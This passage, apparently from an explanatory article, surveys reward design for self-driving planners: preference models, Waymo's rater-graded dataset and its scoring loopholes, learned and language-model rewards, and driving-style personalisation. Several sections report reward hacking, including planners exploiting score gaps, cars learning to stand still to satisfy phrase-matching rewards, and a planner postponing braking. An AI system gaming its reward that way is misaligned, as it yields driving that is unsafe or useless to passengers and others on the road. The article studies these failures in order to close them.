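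P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B)).

If A returns 3 points and B returns 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88 per cent of the time. If the returns are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. Training adjusts the reward until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made.

The fitted points also show trade-offs. Suppose two drives differ only in one hard stop, and 88 per cent of people choose the one without it. The stop then lowers a drive's score by 2 points. If 73 per cent choose a trip that is three minutes shorter but otherwise identical, saving three minutes is worth 1 point. Avoiding the hard stop is therefore worth about six minutes, provided that each minute saved is worth the same.

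In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) reduced the number of questions needed. Their program generated pairs of short simulated drives, chosen so that either answer would rule out many of the remaining possible weights. It learned the weights faster from these pairs than from randomly chosen ones.

Comparisons are much less useful for setting a crash penalty. If a crash scores 20 points lower than a safe drive, the formula predicts that people will choose the crash about once in 500 million comparisons. If it scores 75,000 points lower, they will effectively never choose it. No realistic number of answers could distinguish the two penalties. People would instead have to judge whether a risk is worth taking, such as an extra one-in-a-million chance of a crash to save a minute, and a pair of clips can't show such a small risk.

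The formula also treats disagreement as noise. Ma and colleagues asked ten people familiar with Gran Turismo to compare races, and the participants agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. Under the formula, if the rewards of two races differ by 2 points, each person has an 88 per cent chance of choosing the one with the higher reward, so two people would agree 79 per cent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). But they would agree just as often if 88 per cent of people always preferred one race and the rest always preferred the other. The fitted reward would be the same in both cases, although in the second it would consistently not reflect the minority's tastes.

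### Grades for rare situations

The largest public set of human grades for driving plans is in Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The dataset has 4,021 twenty-second recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. Each validation recording comes with grades for three possible five-second paths from a critical moment.

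Software proposes up to 64 paths and narrows them to about a dozen. A trained rater then picks three, including at least one that is appropriate. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

The raters apply a written reward, so these grades do not simply reflect what people like. Under the basic rule, a path with one legal violation scores 8, and so does one that brakes needlessly and hesitates. The list covers sudden braking but has no separate item for jerky steering or a rough ride.

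To score a new plan, the rater feedback score compares it with the three graded paths after 3 and 5 seconds. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, a plan earns a path's full grade at 3 seconds if it is within 4 m of it lengthwise and 1 m sideways. At 5 seconds, the limits are 7.2 m and 1.8 m. Outside them, the score is

grade × 0.1^(x − 1),

where x is the larger of the two distances, each divided by its limit. The scorer takes the best result from the three paths at each time, averages the two times and raises any total below 4 to 4.

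Suppose a path has a grade of 9, and a plan is 6 m ahead of it at 3 seconds and 7 m ahead at 5 seconds. At 3 seconds x is 1.5, so the score is 9 × 0.1^0.5, or 2.8. At 5 seconds the score is the full 9. If the other two paths are far away, the plan's overall score is 5.9, the average of the two.

Because the minimum score is 4, a crash and a needless stop score the same if both are far from every graded path. Knox and colleagues' parking comparison would reveal this problem.

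Rough driving can also go unpenalized because the limits are wide. Suppose the best path holds a steady 15 m/s. A car could brake at 3 m/s² for one second, accelerate back to 15 m/s over the next, and do the same again starting at 3 seconds. It would be 3 m behind the path at 3 seconds and 6 m behind at 5 seconds, which is close enough for full marks.

Across 19 submitted planners, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the rater feedback score and distance from the recorded human path. They report that Poutine, a planner trained by reinforcement learning on this score, achieved 7.99, while AutoVLA, rewarded for closeness to the human path, achieved 7.56. They attribute the difference mainly to the reward. But the two planners also used different training data, and Poutine had an advantage because it was trained on the score used in the test.

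### Closing two loopholes

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identified two ways for a planner to exploit the score. A plan can go wrong between the checks at 3 and 5 seconds. A planner can also learn to match whichever highly graded path is easiest in the training scenes, because only the best match counts.

Their training reward checks the plan every second and replaces the best match with a weighted sum over all three paths. A path with grade y gets a weight proportional to e^(τy), where τ controls how strongly the highest grades dominate. With τ at 0.3, paths graded 9, 6 and 4 get weights of 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14. A plan that matches only the top path scores 0.61 × 9, or 5.5 points, and one that matches only the lowest scores 0.5. The weights depend only on the grades, so the planner can't change them by moving its plan.

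Lu, Huang and colleagues trained on 338 graded scenes and tested on 100 others, using Waymo's standard score:

| Reward used in training | Standard score on the 100 test scenes |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.70 |
| Best match, checked at 3 and 5 s | 7.99 |
| Best match, checked every second | 7.97 |
| Weighted sum (τ = 1), checked at 3 and 5 s | 8.15 |
| Weighted sum (τ = 1), checked every second | 8.13 |
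| Weighted sum (τ = 0.3), checked every second | 8.21 |
| All three paths weighted equally, checked every second | 7.83 |

The weighted sum accounts for the improvement, while the extra checks made almost no difference. But the standard score is measured only at 3 and 5 seconds, so it could not have detected better driving in between. Lu, Huang and colleagues also picked the best point in each training run using the same 100 scenes, which makes small differences unreliable.

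The recorded human drives scored 8.13, so learning from grades can make a planner as good as the drivers it first copied, and perhaps better. Even before reinforcement learning, the best of 128 plans per scene scored 9.14, although picking that plan required the raters' grades.

Much of the gain did not carry over to new scenes. The average score rose by 1.26 points across all the graded scenes, including those used for training, but by only 0.52 on the test scenes. In one variant, which generated all its training plans for a single type of manoeuvre, the training score kept rising while the test score fell. Lu, Huang and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, but with only 338 training scenes, it could also be ordinary overfitting.

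Raters who grade each plan separately also can't detect a planner that, like Qwen-Drive, keeps postponing braking. Xu and colleagues chose to have plans graded separately because simulating realistic camera images was too expensive.

### A network that predicts the grade

Human grades cover only a few hundred scenes, but a reward model can learn to grade any path in any scene. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one with a billion parameters. The model receives the front camera view, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and a proposed path. It writes a short explanation and then scores the path.

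No person graded the roughly 200,000 training examples. A simulator calculated the parts of PDMS, a simple rule checked whether the path followed the navigation command, and a larger vision-language model judged whether it ran a red light or crossed a solid line. Chen and colleagues added paths from other recordings and from automated planners so that the examples would include bad driving.

On 5,000 test examples, DriveReward was right 81 per cent of the time about collisions and equally often about leaving the road. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, with eight times as many parameters, was right 64 per cent of the time on each. DriveReward's accuracy for legality was 98 per cent, but this measures agreement with the larger model's labels, which may be wrong. Chen and colleagues left comfort out of the test because nearly every path in the data had a perfect comfort score.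 The reward model therefore had few examples of uncomfortable plans to learn from.

Used as a training reward, its predicted PDMS raised two planners' real PDMS in NAVSIM from 80.8 to 82.2 and from 85.6 to 86.8. Training the same planners with PDMS calculated by rules raised their scores to 83.3 and 87.9, so the learned reward produced about half as much improvement. Unlike the rules, however, it needs no map or labelled positions of other vehicles.

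Chen and colleagues also used it to train a planner for Bench2Drive, whose simulated streets it had never seen:

| Reward used in training | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| PDMS calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDMS plus predicted legality and command following | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

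The fall in comfort is weaker evidence of a rougher ride than it looks. The comfort score of 46 that Chen and colleagues list for VAD matches Bench2Drive's original measure, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found to reward mainly standing still. A planner that gets stuck less often would lose points on that measure even if its ride were just as smooth. The higher success rates suggest that this explains at least part of the fall.

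### Rewards from language models

Language models are trained on a lot of text about driving, so researchers have also used them to write reward functions or as judges. In *REvolve* (2024), GPT-4 writes a set of reward functions as code, then repeatedly alters and combines them. People's feedback on the resulting drives determines which functions are kept.

A vision-language model can also score the scene directly. It converts an image into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for phrases such as "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur". The reward rises as the image's list gets closer to the good phrase's list and further from the bad one's.

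Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, compared both approaches with hand-written rewards in CARLA, using the same network design throughout. These are the shares of trips completed without a collision, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best hand-written reward | 0.73 |
| REvolve, with human feedback | 0.83 |
| REvolve, automated version | 0.63 |
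| Four rewards based on images and phrases alone | 0.00 |
| DriveMind, which combines phrases with written vehicle terms | 0.97 |
| DriveMind without the language-based term for the current scene | 0.67 |
| DriveMind without the written vehicle terms | 0.00 |

The four cars rewarded only for matching phrases averaged about half a kilometre per hour or less. A stationary car fits "no collisions occur" perfectly, so the reward probably taught them to stand still. DriveMind's written terms cover speed, lane position, direction and sideways stability, and without them it hardly moved either. The language-based term clearly helped, but it could not replace the written ones. None of these measures covers ride comfort.

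The best evidence that language models can write reward functions comes from Gran Turismo. Ma and colleagues asked a model to write a reward function, telling it only that the driver should win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of up to four rounds, a vision-language model compared the trained drivers, and one of the researchers commented on the driver it judged best. In all ten runs, the final driver spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five drivers trained on the experts' reward. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten drivers met that standard.

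Most of the failed drivers still raced, but with too much contact or too many shortcuts. Human comments therefore mattered most for the manner of driving. The vision-language judge's choices agreed with people's 74 per cent of the time when given driving data and video, but only 63 per cent with video alone.

The generated rewards also had very similar components. After Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights, the rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best one the model had written, so the model was less consistent in weighting the components of a racing reward than in choosing them.

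### Whose style should the car learn?

People differ in how they like to drive. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labelled nearly 30,000 recorded scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative. It combined rules about speed, acceleration and gaps with a vision-language model's judgement, and people checked difficult cases. A scene was labelled aggressive if either the rules or the model classed it that way, but conservative only if both did. Attempts to use finer levels produced ambiguous, overlapping categories.

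They then adapted PDMS to each style. The comfort limits are 20 per cent tighter for conservative driving and 20 per cent looser for aggressive driving. The TTC thresholds are 0.8 seconds for aggressive driving, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative. The progress score now falls if the car covers either more or less ground than the human did, instead of rewarding it for going as far as possible. If the human covered 30 m in four seconds, a car that covers 33 m scores 0.7 for progress and one that covers 36 m scores zero.

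PDMS's limits are so loose that even the conservative settings are lenient. Tightening the jerk limit given in *iPad* by 20 per cent still leaves it at 6.7 m/s³.

Giving the DiffusionDrive planner the style label raised its adapted score from 79.3 to 84.1. Its comfort score rose only from 99.7 to 99.9, so the looser and tighter limits had almost no effect on the result. Most of the gain came from other parts of the score, such as matching the human's progress.

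Three labels may still be too coarse. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called Person2Drive, built from recordings of 50 people driving in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove two routes eight times and two others twice. Dong and colleagues described each person's style with ten measurements and calculated a similarity score, where 1 means identical. Repeated drives by the same person scored 0.94 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.68. People therefore have recognisable styles, at least on these routes.

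Teaching those styles to a planner proved much harder. Dong and colleagues trained a reward model to recognise style and used it to tune a planner separately for each driver. This raised the planner's average similarity to its driver from 0.665 to 0.680, which is only about as similar as another randomly chosen person would be. In a separate comparison, inverse reinforcement learning reached 0.66, preference learning 0.68 and their own method 0.71.

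In a study with 50 participants, 76 per cent preferred the tuned planner to the original on one route and 72 per cent on another. But tuning had also raised the planner's driving score from 58 to 70, so participants may have preferred it because it drove better. Comparing it with a planner tuned to somebody else would test whether the personal style mattered.

A person's own driving may also be the wrong target. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this in a driving simulator for *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and they chose the style they believed was theirs. A passenger's choices between drives are therefore better evidence of what they find comfortable than recordings of their own driving.

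The passenger's choices still don't reflect the judgements of other people on the road. To protect cyclists, for example, the designer would have to collect cyclists' judgements too, or write a minimum clearance around them into the reward.
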